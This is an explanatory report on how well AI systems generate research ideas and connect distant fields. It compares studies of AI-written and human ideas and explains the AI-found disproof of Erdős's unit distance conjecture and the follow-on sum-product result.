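Synthesis matters most for connecting fields, and it was the least reliable step. These percentages correspond to 47 of 55 statements for data analysis, 23 of 28 for literature and 11 of 19 for synthesis. With so few synthesis statements, the true rate for that step could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent.

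Some of the errors in synthesis probably began in earlier steps. Suppose a conclusion needs one correct result from data and one correct claim from the literature, and that errors in the two are independent. Both would be correct 0.855 × 0.821 = 70 percent of the time, so even perfect reasoning would produce a well-founded conclusion only that often. A rate of 57.9 percent would then mean that the reasoning succeeded in about 82 percent of the cases where both inputs were correct. On these assumptions, Kosmos was about as reliable at combining findings as at reporting them, and its conclusions were worse mainly because they depended on more things being true.

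The same arithmetic applies to Swanson's method. A link from A to C through B depends on two claims from the literature, and at Kosmos's rate of 82.1 percent, both would be correct 67 percent of the time. A chain of four such claims would be fully correct only 45 percent of the time. Connecting two fields with little in common will often take more steps, though a longer chain does not always mean a more distant connection. An agent can reduce these errors by checking each claim against its source or rerunning the analysis. Finding out whether A affects C still requires an experiment, and for a distant connection, the people best able to design it may work in two different fields.

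## Comparing research ideas written by AI with those of human researchers

Laboratories have tested only a few AI proposals, and people usually chose the problem first. To find out what language models propose when people don't choose the problem, researchers have collected thousands of AI-written ideas and compared them with the ideas in published papers. Two such studies from 2026 seem to disagree. In one, models proposed connecting separate lines of work four to five times as often as human researchers did. In the other, AI research agents produced ideas that were closer to their starting papers than human researchers' ideas were, and that covered a narrower range.

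### How often models propose a connection

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas that AI models generated from the same earlier work. About half the papers came from machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers many sciences. For each paper, a language model summarised the central idea as a motivation and a method, then picked out the few earlier papers that had most directly shaped it. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each wrote its own motivation and method.

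Each idea then received two main labels. The first gives the reason for the research: a contradiction, a missing explanation, an assumption that is too narrow, a lack of evidence, a risk of failure, a shortage of resources, or a "bridge opportunity", meaning separate lines of work should be connected. The second gives the type of contribution: synthesis of separate work, wider scope, greater reliability, formal theory, systematic measurement, a new tool or system, or a better way of searching and optimising.

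| Label | Papers | Human ideas | Ideas from the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge opportunity | All | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| | Machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| | *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis | All | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| | Machine learning | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| | *Nature Communications* | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, applied all the labels. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for the reasons and 0.81 for the contributions. These figures may be somewhat inflated because the researchers saw the model's label before judging whether it was acceptable.

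Chen and colleagues measured how evenly the ideas were spread over the seven labels with normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log₂ 7) × Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of ideas with a given label, and the sum runs over all seven labels. H is 1 if every label is equally common and 0 if every idea has the same label. If half the ideas had one label and the rest were spread evenly over the other six, H would be 0.82. Human ideas scored about 0.93 for reasons and 0.92 for contributions. The models scored between 0.55 and 0.76 for reasons, so besides overusing bridging, they must have produced few ideas with several of the other labels. For example, 81 percent of the small model Qwen3-8B's ideas were labeled as bridge opportunities or missing explanations. The models' contributions were more varied, scoring between 0.72 and 0.88.

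The original prompt asked for a motivation that would "synthesize the research gap", which might have encouraged connections. With more neutral wording, bridging fell from 50 to 45 percent for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52 to 55 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models bridged more often when given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Reasoning at length before answering also raised the rate, to 71 percent for Qwen3-8B and 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

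The task may still explain part of the gap. Anyone given six papers and asked for one new idea will be tempted to combine the papers. The human researchers were not given this task, and they could draw on failed experiments and conversations with colleagues. Their ideas more often changed one specific part of an existing method. When a model summarized each idea in one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" for 34 percent of ideas from two of the models and 2 percent of human ideas. The main verb was "replace" for 9 percent of human ideas and 1 percent of the models' ideas.

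### How far the ideas move

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured where AI ideas end up rather than how they are described. They ran five language models in five agent frameworks, which are ways of organising a model's work. The frameworks included a single prompt and a reconstruction of Co-Scientist, the system whose drug proposals did well in cell experiments. Each run started with five papers from one of 155 research areas, and every framework except the single prompt could search for more. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas in 12 fields.

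Tang and Yang used a language model to represent the meaning of each idea and each human paper as a vector. They measured the distance between two texts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so the distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. They also counted how many of the next year's main topics the ideas covered. They defined main topics as the most frequent 10 percent of keywords in the field's papers.

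| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Human papers used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two ideas in an area | 0.554 | 0.599 | The starting papers |
| Distance from the average position of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing at least one of them |
| Share of next year's main topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing at least one of them |

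Human papers were more spread out than AI ideas in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, the AI ideas were slightly more spread out, by 0.008, but the difference was not statistically significant. These ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers and covered fewer of the next year's topics than human work did, so their greater spread isn't evidence that the agents made longer jumps.

The distance between ideas and their starting papers depended considerably on the framework. It was 0.265 for the single prompt and 0.382 for Agent Laboratory, in which one agent plays a postdoctoral researcher and another a doctoral student, compared with 0.410 for human ideas. But Agent Laboratory's ideas covered only 25.0 percent of the next year's topics, compared with 33.1 percent for the single prompt. Agents can therefore produce ideas further from their starting papers without better matching the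 topics human researchers take up next.

According to Tang and Yang, 90.4 percent of the agents' ideas used a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5 percent asked a new research question.

### Connections between nearby ideas

The two studies are compatible because a proposal can connect ideas that are already close together. Chen and colleagues label proposals by how they present their purpose, whereas Tang and Yang measure how far the content has moved. A model can describe its proposal as uniting separate lines of work even when those lines are different solutions to the same problem.

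One of Tang and Yang's examples starts with five papers on graph learning, in which a program learns from networks of linked items. All five dealt with similar problems, such as how to detect relationships between items many links apart. One agent responded by proposing "PolyWalk-LR", which combines local message passing, random walks, polynomial attention and a matrix of relations between labels. Each of these techniques matches something in the starting papers, and specialists in graph learning would probably know all four. Combining them is a much smaller leap than applying image processing from astronomy to breast screening.

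Data from Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They scored how evenly each proposal resembled the earlier papers it was based on, with 1 meaning equal resemblance to all of them. Human ideas scored 0.72, while ideas from the two models tested scored 0.65 and 0.67. The differences are small, but if the models were more inclined than people to connect papers, their ideas should have scored higher.

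The labels probably also miss many connections that people make. If a biologist replaces a slow calculation with a faster one from physics, the main label might well be "shortage of resources", because that is the problem the work solves. In the citation data of Uzzi and colleagues, about half of papers by three or more authors cited some unusual pairs of journals. That measure is very different, but it suggests that 12.1 percent underestimates how often human researchers combine ideas from separate places.

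Models can link distant things when someone supplies them. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), 75 people and a range of models looked for valid associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things, and nearly every model outscored the people. The models in the other two studies may therefore have linked closely related things more because of what they read and how they search than because they can't recognize distant links.

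### Published papers and first drafts

The models in the first study read earlier papers that were closely related by design, and those in the second read five starting papers from a single research area. Neither study asked a model what, for example, an astronomy paper and a cancer research paper had in common. Many researchers would use models on closely related papers like these, but the results don't measure how well models connect distant fields.

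The second study's measures of breadth and distance may also favour human papers. A proposal that blends five papers will tend to lie between them, close to their average position and to other blends. A later human paper counts as follow-on work even if it cites only one of the five in passing. For example, a medical paper that borrows a statistical technique would cite the paper that introduced the technique, and could lie very far from the other four.

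A more serious problem is that the human ideas had all survived selection. Researchers had chosen them over other ideas, carried out the work and got it past reviewers, whereas the AI ideas went into the comparison almost as the models wrote them. Selection alone could produce a large gap in bridging, as these invented figures show.

| Human ideas | First thoughts | Share that reach publication | Published |
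|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Other ideas | 60 | 50% | 30 |

Connections make up 40 percent of these researchers' first thoughts but only 12 percent of their published ideas. If real researchers are like this, models' ideas resemble people's first thoughts, and models mainly lack the ability to recognise and discard weak connections. Neither study collected researchers' abandoned ideas, so neither can rule this out.

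A laboratory would also filter a model's ideas before using them. The system in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) generated 100 ideas for each participating scientist but showed them only six, because the most useful ideas may be at the top of a large pool. But filtering could make AI ideas better without making them more varied, since it can only choose from what the model has produced.

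In Tang and Yang, four small models with 8 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did 99 percent of the runs. The larger GPT-5.4 did 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all with starting papers from 2022. Its ideas had a breadth of 0.518, against 0.585 for comparable human papers, and a distance of 0.289, against 0.411. Both gaps were wider than for any of the small models, so greater capability did not obviously narrow the gaps. But GPT-5.4 is only one large model, and it is weaker than the best models now available.

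Tang and Yang's claim about scientific impact is much weaker than their other results. New AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers. The AI ideas scored 0.387 by this method, while the human follow-on papers scored 0.492 based on their own citations. A fair comparison would have used estimated scores for the human papers too. The estimates may also hide the quality of an outstanding idea, since the 20 papers most similar to it may be ordinary. When Tang and Yang tested the method on human papers, the correlation between estimated and actual citation scores was only 0.155.

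### Expert ratings before and after the experiments

Earlier work asked experts to judge ideas one at a time. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one idea each. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model put all the proposals into the same style. The 79 expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from people, gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. For feasibility, the AI ideas scored 6.34 and the human ideas 6.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

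The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed their ideas at about the top 43 percent of their own past work. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and asked whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter, the groups agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

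The study also found a lack of variety, which later work measured on a larger scale. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic and was told not to repeat itself, but only about 200 were distinct. A reviewer who sees a handful of ideas can't notice this, because each may look original even if the model has proposed something very similar dozens of times.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within their chosen topics and spent about 100 hours on it. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the core method. New reviewers then judged the resulting short papers without knowing which ideas came from AI.

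| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, the difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once.

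Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs. The AI ideas were also harder to carry out as written. Six of them called for people to evaluate a model's output, and the researchers switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left these six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell more than those of the human ideas.

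All the ideas were about prompting language models, and neither study measured how distant the concepts combined in each idea were. The fall in scores is still a reason for caution about AI ideas that combine different fields. These reviewers overrated AI ideas in their own specialty, and they would presumably find it even harder to spot flaws in an idea that relied on a field they didn't know.

### Asking for longer jumps

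One simple way to get more distant combinations is to supply a random source of inspiration. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for ten everyday products. Some had to borrow a property from an unrelated thing, such as a cactus for a backpack, while others started from a user need. About 1,000 people rated the results.

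The random source made people's ideas more original on average, but not the models', which were already more original than people's. People benefited from almost any source, whereas only the highest-rated models benefited, and only from the more distant half of the pairings. A moderately distant source may add little for a model that would have thought of it anyway. However, product features are an easier test than scientific hypotheses because a surprising feature doesn't have to be true.

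Inspiration from a distant field can make research proposals less novel. In *More Than Can Be Said* (2026), a plainly prompted model that received inspiration from an unrelated field produced proposals that scored lower for novelty and impact but higher for feasibility. It seems to have proposed solutions that were easier to implement. InciteResearch, a purpose-built system, scored higher than the plain model for novelty and impact but lower for feasibility.

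Other systems search a network of concepts. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ideation*, built one from about 100,000 AI papers, with a link between two keywords whenever they appeared in the same paper. Their agent works as follows:

1. It starts with a few keywords and examines their neighbours in the network.
2. It adds the most promising neighbour and writes a research idea that uses the whole set.
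3. A critic, trained on real peer reviews, comments on the idea's novelty and feasibility.
4. Once the set is full, the agent either replaces a keyword or revises the idea, and repeats the process.

The ideas scored 3.76 for novelty and 3.88 for feasibility, almost the same as the 3.71 and 3.91 for accepted conference papers. The ideas were apparently about as good as the papers, but the topics they combined were closely related. Each new keyword had already appeared in a paper with one of the existing keywords, and all the papers were about AI.

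In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) built a team of AI agents and gave them the research backgrounds of a real paper's authors. The agents searched the literature and criticised each other's proposals over several rounds. Their ideas were more varied and novel than those of earlier systems, and their quality fell between that of rejected and accepted papers at a leading machine learning conference. The system worked only within natural language processing.

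A little evidence from scientists suggests that combining more distant concepts can be worthwhile. In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science* (2025), scientists found 61 of 266 suggested pairs of concepts interesting, or 23 percent. Nine of the pairs chosen by the model had been three links apart in the network of concepts, and the scientists found five of these interesting. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 86 percent. There were also many pairs that the scientists couldn't classify, often because they had never heard of one of the concepts, which is especially likely with distant combinations.

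AI judges don't have the same gaps in vocabulary, but their ratings of quality are unreliable. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three doctoral students rated 20 ideas that an AI judge had also rated. The judge's ratings correlated with the students' at 0.68 for novelty relative to the papers supplied, but only 0.31 for quality. Scores can also hide the drawbacks of distant ideas if the judge is told to allow for them. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026) tells its judge to keep in mind that ideas from distant fields may inherently be less practical, so a high score for usefulness doesn't mean that a distant idea would work as well as a nearby one.

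### Searching where no community is looking

The most thorough attempt to escape familiar territory is *The Alien Space of Science*, by Artiles, Rahaman and colleagues, who used 16,068 papers about language models. A program reduced them to 273 reusable ideas, mostly techniques and ways of training or testing a model, which form about 3.35 million sets of three. One small model learned which ideas tend to appear together in papers, and gave each set a coherence score. Another compared each set with the past work of almost 40,000 authors, and gave it a high unavailability score if even the best-placed group of authors was far from it. With both scores expressed in standard deviations from the average, the program ranked the sets by

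0.3 × coherence + 0.7 × unavailability

A conventional set with a coherence of 2 and an unavailability of 0 would score 0.6. A stranger one with a coherence of 1 and an unavailability of 2 would score 1.7 and rank higher. Claude then turned the best 300 sets into short research ideas.

For comparison, Claude and Gemini each chose 300 sets from the full list of ideas, and another 300 were drawn at random. Artiles and colleagues measured variety as the effective number of different ideas, which is 1 if all 300 are identical and 300 if they have nothing in common. An automated system also ran small experiments on ten ideas from each of four methods and wrote reports, and an AI judge ranked the reports.

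| How the sets were chosen | Effective number of different ideas | Average human rating | Average rank of reports (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and unavailability scores | 225 | 4.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude, 300 separate requests | 57 | 4.03 | 0.57 |
| Claude, all 300 in one request | 198 | Not rated | Not tested |
| Gemini, 300 separate requests | 97 | 3.68 | 0.50 |
| Random draw | 250 | 3.75 | 0.30 |

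Claude's variety more than tripled when it could see the ideas it had already chosen. Some of the narrowness in other studies may therefore come from asking a model similar questions many times without showing it its earlier answers. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked for one idea at a time. Showing a model its earlier answers is much simpler than training new models, but it left more overlap. In Claude's single list, 82 percent of the ideas shared at least two of their three components with another idea, compared with 51 percent of those chosen by the scoring models.

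The human ratings suggest that quality did not fall, but they came from only ten people, who each rated one idea per method. Their ratings of random combinations differed little from their ratings of the rest, although the random combinations did far worse in the experiments. As with the ideas that Si and colleagues tested, weaknesses became clearer when someone, or here software, tried to carry out the work. Two members of the team, Martin Weiss and Nasim Rahaman, co-founded a company that develops research-discovery tools, so an independent replication would be valuable.

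Ideas could also drift back to familiar subjects during the experiments. Only two of Claude's ten ideas initially involved interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of the final reports did. None of the reports on ideas chosen by the scoring models involved it. A laboratory that wants unusual results may therefore have to steer its agents away from popular topics during the experiments as well as when they choose an idea.

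Artiles and colleagues trained the scoring models only on pre-2025 papers and checked their 10,000 top-ranked sets against papers from 2025. Changing the weight on unavailability had a large effect.

| Weight on unavailability | Sets that appeared in 2025 papers | Of these, sets never combined before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |

Choosing 10,000 sets at random would have matched about 21 sets in 2025 papers, including 12 that were new. A moderate weight therefore helped the method find new combinations, but it found fewer at higher weights. The main experiment used a weight of 0.7. The small number of matches at high weights doesn't prove that the ideas were bad, since the method was meant to find directions that researchers were unlikely to take within a year.

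All of this took place within research on language models, where even the most distant communities share a good deal of vocabulary and often attend the same conferences. Extending the method to AI as a whole would require about 30,000 component ideas, according to Artiles and colleagues, and these form about 4.5 trillion sets of three. The scoring models took up to 15 minutes to rank 3.35 million sets, so ranking them all could take almost 40 years at that speed, unless a faster filter removed most sets first. The coherence score also depends on which ideas have appeared together in papers. Fields that rarely meet have few such papers, so the score is least informative for the combinations that matter most for connecting distant fields.

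## How AI solved open problems in mathematics

A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it, whereas experts can admire a research idea that later fails. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules, and a proof that passes is correct no matter how its author found it. Mathematics therefore has a record of AI ideas that certainly work, including the clearest case so far of an AI model connecting distant fields.

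Many of the first problems that AI was said to have solved were posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that in many cases the model had only found an answer already in the literature. By the time he published that post on 8 May 2026, a model had produced PhD-level research for him in about an hour. Twelve days later, OpenAI announced the disproof of one of Erdős's favourite conjectures.

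### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair is shared by two points.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance on the same grid. Each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four are along the axes, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. A large grid of n points therefore has about 6n pairs at distance 5, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns them into pairs at distance 1.

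The Gaussian integers show which distances work best. They are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each corresponds to a grid point whose squared distance from the centre is a² + b². Some ordinary primes split into two Gaussian integer factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a number whose squared distance is 5 × 13 = 65. The four possible products are 4 + 7i, 4 − 7i, 8 + i and 8 − i. Quarter turns produce four points from each, so 16 points lie at distance √65 from the centre.

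Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of partners a point has, but it also lengthens the distance, and the grid must be at least about that wide. The first three such primes give 32 partners in a grid of at least about 1,100 points, and the first nine give 2,048 partners in a grid of at least about 11 trillion. The number of partners is therefore about 1,100^0.49 in the first case and (11 trillion)^0.25 in the second, and the exponent keeps falling towards zero as the grid grows.

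Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the number of partners per point would always grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, however small. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper limit, proved in 1984, allows about n^(4/3) pairs in total, which was far more than mathematicians knew how to construct.

### Number systems of growing size

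The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from an internal general-purpose model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems (OpenAI, 2026). Nine mathematicians checked the argument and shortened it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents the shorter proof and a personal reflection from each mathematician.

The model kept Erdős's approach but replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number fields. A number field adds the solutions of certain equations to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. Each number a + bi takes two, a and b, so the degree is 2. If the field also includes √5, its numbers have the form a + b√5 + ci + di√5, so its degree is 4.

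The whole numbers of such a field crowd together without limit in the plane, so the construction plots only some of them. Because √5 and −√5 follow the same rules of arithmetic, each number has a second version in which one replaces the other. For example, 9 − 4√5 is about 0.06, while its second version, 9 + 4√5, is about 17.9. Only finitely many numbers stay below a certain size in every version, and the construction keeps these and plots one version of each.

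The model chose fields in which any number of length 1 in one version has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a point moves it by exactly 1 in every version, so the result stays in the set unless the point was near the edge. The more numbers of length 1 the field has, the more partners at distance 1 the points have.

Raising the degree of the field gives more choices from each prime. In the Gaussian integers, a prime such as 101 splits into one pair of factors. In a suitable field of degree 2f, it splits into f pairs, so choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations. The number of points also grows exponentially with f. To use invented figures, if there are 1,000^f points and each has 2^f partners, the number of partners is about the number of points to the power 0.1, whatever the value of f. Erdős's exponent shrank because he needed ever larger primes to get more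 choices, whereas the new construction keeps the same primes and raises the degree, so its exponent stays fixed.

Two problems could cancel the gain. The first is that some combinations of factors don't correspond to a number in the field. The proof therefore sorts the combinations into classes and compares members of the largest class, because their ratios do correspond to numbers. If 1,024 combinations fall into 8 classes, one class must contain at least 128. The second problem is that numbers usually become sparser as the degree rises, so the proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which this thinning is limited. Algebraic number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, called infinite class field towers, and how to make chosen primes split in every field of the tower.

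The simplified proof gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, with δ about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) sharpened each step and raised the exponent to 1.014. With that exponent, the number of partners per point doubles each time the number of points grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹. The improvement has no practical use, but any fixed exponent above 1 contradicts Erdős's conjecture.

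### What the disproof required

This result connected two fields by using methods from algebraic number theory to solve a problem in geometry. The research communities were far apart. Three of the number theorists who wrote reflections in Alon and colleagues, Daniel Litt, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had either never heard of the problem or knew little about it. The mathematics was closer, since Erdős's own construction already used number theory, and other researchers had used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions.

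Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the disproof:

1. spend a lot of time on the unit distance problem;
2. try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it;
3. think that other number fields were worth a long exploration;
4. know enough class field theory to see that existing results would complete the construction.

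Only the fourth condition mainly requires knowledge from another field. Suppose one mathematician in ten meets each condition, independently of the others. Then one in 10,000 meets all four. Teaching everyone class field theory would raise this tenfold, to one in 1,000, but the other three conditions would still rule out the remaining 999. These figures are invented, and in reality someone who knows class field theory is probably more likely to explore number fields. But the example shows how a discovery can depend on a distant field even when knowledge of that field isn't the main obstacle.

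In his reflection, Sawin explains why the third condition was so demanding. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and let the set of points grow. Sawin calculates that this recovers Erdős's bound whichever field one chooses, so an expert who tried degree 4, then 6, then 8 would see no improvement and have no reason to go on. The gain appears only when the limit on size stays fixed and the degree grows indefinitely. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he describes that as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out.

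The model kept going where Tsimerman had stopped. Shankar, who read its recorded reasoning, reports that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, and became methodical once it reached the right one. Its wide knowledge supplied both the ideas to try and the theorems that finished the proof. Persistence also mattered, because the model spent its time on an approach that seemed unlikely to work. Bloom likewise credits a combination of superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of technical tools.

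Wood believes that the nine mathematicians could have found a counterexample themselves if they had worked on it for as long as they spent studying the AI's proof, but nobody had a reason to bring them together. This resembles the team problem in Agrawal and colleagues' model, where useful combinations of knowledge go unexamined because the people who have the parts aren't connected. An AI trained on work from many fields doesn't need to assemble a team. Wood also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI has presented a wrong proof as correct.

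Litt suggests two reasons why well-known problems with short solutions can stay open. Researchers may have fixed on a poor approach or a false belief, or the solution may need ideas from an area that most of them don't know. Broad knowledge helps only with the second. Both reasons applied to the unit distance problem, so this case doesn't show which is more common. Litt also notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a person chooses a few questions and studies them deeply. Attempting whole lists can include neglected problems that no specialist would spend time on.

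### How long a hint an expert would need

In the same collection, Gowers tries to measure how difficult the proof was. He asks how long a hint an expert would need to reconstruct it, and gives the difficulty roughly as

2^k + t

where k is the length of the hint in bits and t is the time the expert takes to find the proof with its help. The first term covers the option of doing without the hint and trying every possible one. A 10-bit hint picks out one of 1,024 possibilities, so a system that can make a thousand times as many attempts as a person can replace a hint of about 10 bits. A million times as many attempts replaces only about 20 bits. Sheer numbers are therefore enough for proofs with short hints but soon become useless for longer ones.

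Gowers thinks the hints an expert would need to disprove the unit distance conjecture are fairly short. The first is to look for a counterexample, which he counts as more than one bit of information because hardly anyone expected to find one. A generic suggestion to generalise the known construction would help the expert make some further progress, and Sawin proposed a more specific hint about using fields of increasing degree. Most of the remaining ideas were already in the literature. Larry Guth and Nets Katz solved a related problem about how few different distances n points can have. Gowers guesses that their solution would have needed a much longer sequence of hints, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

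On this account, a person needs a longer hint when the fields are further apart, because they may never have heard of the technique. Distance adds less to the hint for a model that knows the technique and can try it with little effort. Gowers concludes that AI may have a distinct advantage in problems where a surprising connection leads to a fairly simple proof. He offers this as a guess, since nobody has measured hint lengths for a collection of real proofs. He also expected AI to go further before long.

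### Carrying the idea to another conjecture

Once the disproof was public, mathematicians could use the idea behind it themselves. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. A later example is the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős made in the 1970s.

The conjecture was about how many different sums and how many different products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have 55 sums but only 19 products. The conjecture was that for a large set, at least one of the two counts must be close to the square of the set's size.

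*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) constructs sets whose numbers of distinct sums and distinct products are both at most the set's size to the power 2 − c, for a small fixed c. An earlier example consisted of the products of a run of consecutive numbers and a short sequence of powers. Both counts were below the maximum, but only by a factor that grows very slowly. Bloom and colleagues adapted this example to number fields of growing degree. They replaced the run of numbers with a box of whole numbers from the field, and the powers with the field's units, which are whole numbers whose reciprocals are also whole numbers in the field. For example, 9 + 4√5 is a unit because its reciprocal is 9 − 4√5. Fields of high degree can have enough units to reduce both counts by a fixed power of the set's size. The conjecture remains open for ordinary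 integers, the case that interested Erdős most.

Bloom and colleagues credit the unit distance result with inspiring them to try again. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma, but people supplied all the main ideas. The construction needed much less number theory than the unit distance disproof. So the AI's connection proved useful beyond the problem it solved, through the work of human experts. Citation counts would eventually reflect this influence, but a count of AI-solved problems does not.

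The technique also has limits. In his reflection on the disproof, Sawin considered applying it to two close relatives of the unit distance problem, one about the number of different distances and the other about points in three dimensions, but both face serious obstacles. In the first problem, each prime improves the result by a factor only slightly above 1, which is too little to offset the thinning of the fields.

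### Counterexamples and the sense of when to stop

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems. One gave the first example of a non-sofic group, a system of symmetries that finite systems can't approximate. Another concerned networks in which every two points are joined by a link in one of k colours. It showed that the size of the largest such network without a single-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially with k.

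Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all of the most famous AI results up to then were examples or counterexamples. These included the unit distance disproof and the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which held that any polynomial map that passes a certain local test can be reversed. Models could also prove general statements. One of the ten results listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* gives the largest possible volume of a certain kind of convex body in every dimension. But AI's strongest general theorems had mostly not matched its strongest counterexamples.

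Logical form alone doesn't explain this pattern. Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. This is equivalent to saying that a threshold exists beyond which every odd number is such a sum, but Vinogradov wasn't looking for an example. Mathematicians trying to prove a general statement also spend much of their time looking for things, such as a stronger hypothesis or a useful intermediate property. If AI were simply good at finding things that exist, it should be just as good at finding these.

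Gowers's explanation is that some ways of searching suit a system that has wide knowledge and can keep trying for a long time. It can test standard examples one after another, pick an example at random, or build one step by step to meet a list of easy requirements. Other ways depend on judging whether the work is making progress. A mathematician might leave an object partly undefined and work out the rest from what the proof requires, or make a guess, see why it fails and correct it. Gowers calls this judgement "nose", the sense of which approaches to abandon.

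That sense quickly becomes more valuable as an argument gets longer. Suppose there are ten options at each step. A five-step proof has 100,000 possible paths, which a machine could try one by one. A 20-step proof has 10²⁰, and a machine that tried a billion a day would need about 270 million years to try them all. A mathematician who could safely reject eight of the ten options at every step would have only about a million of those 20-step paths left.

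When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that looked promising until he thought about them. It also reported reducing a question to a narrower one, sometimes five times without obvious progress. Gowers thinks judgement might be slow to improve because published proofs leave out the dead ends that preceded them, which gives models little to learn from, and because a system that can try everything has little need to become selective. He suggests penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends. He would accept that AI had overcome the problem if it produced a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying.

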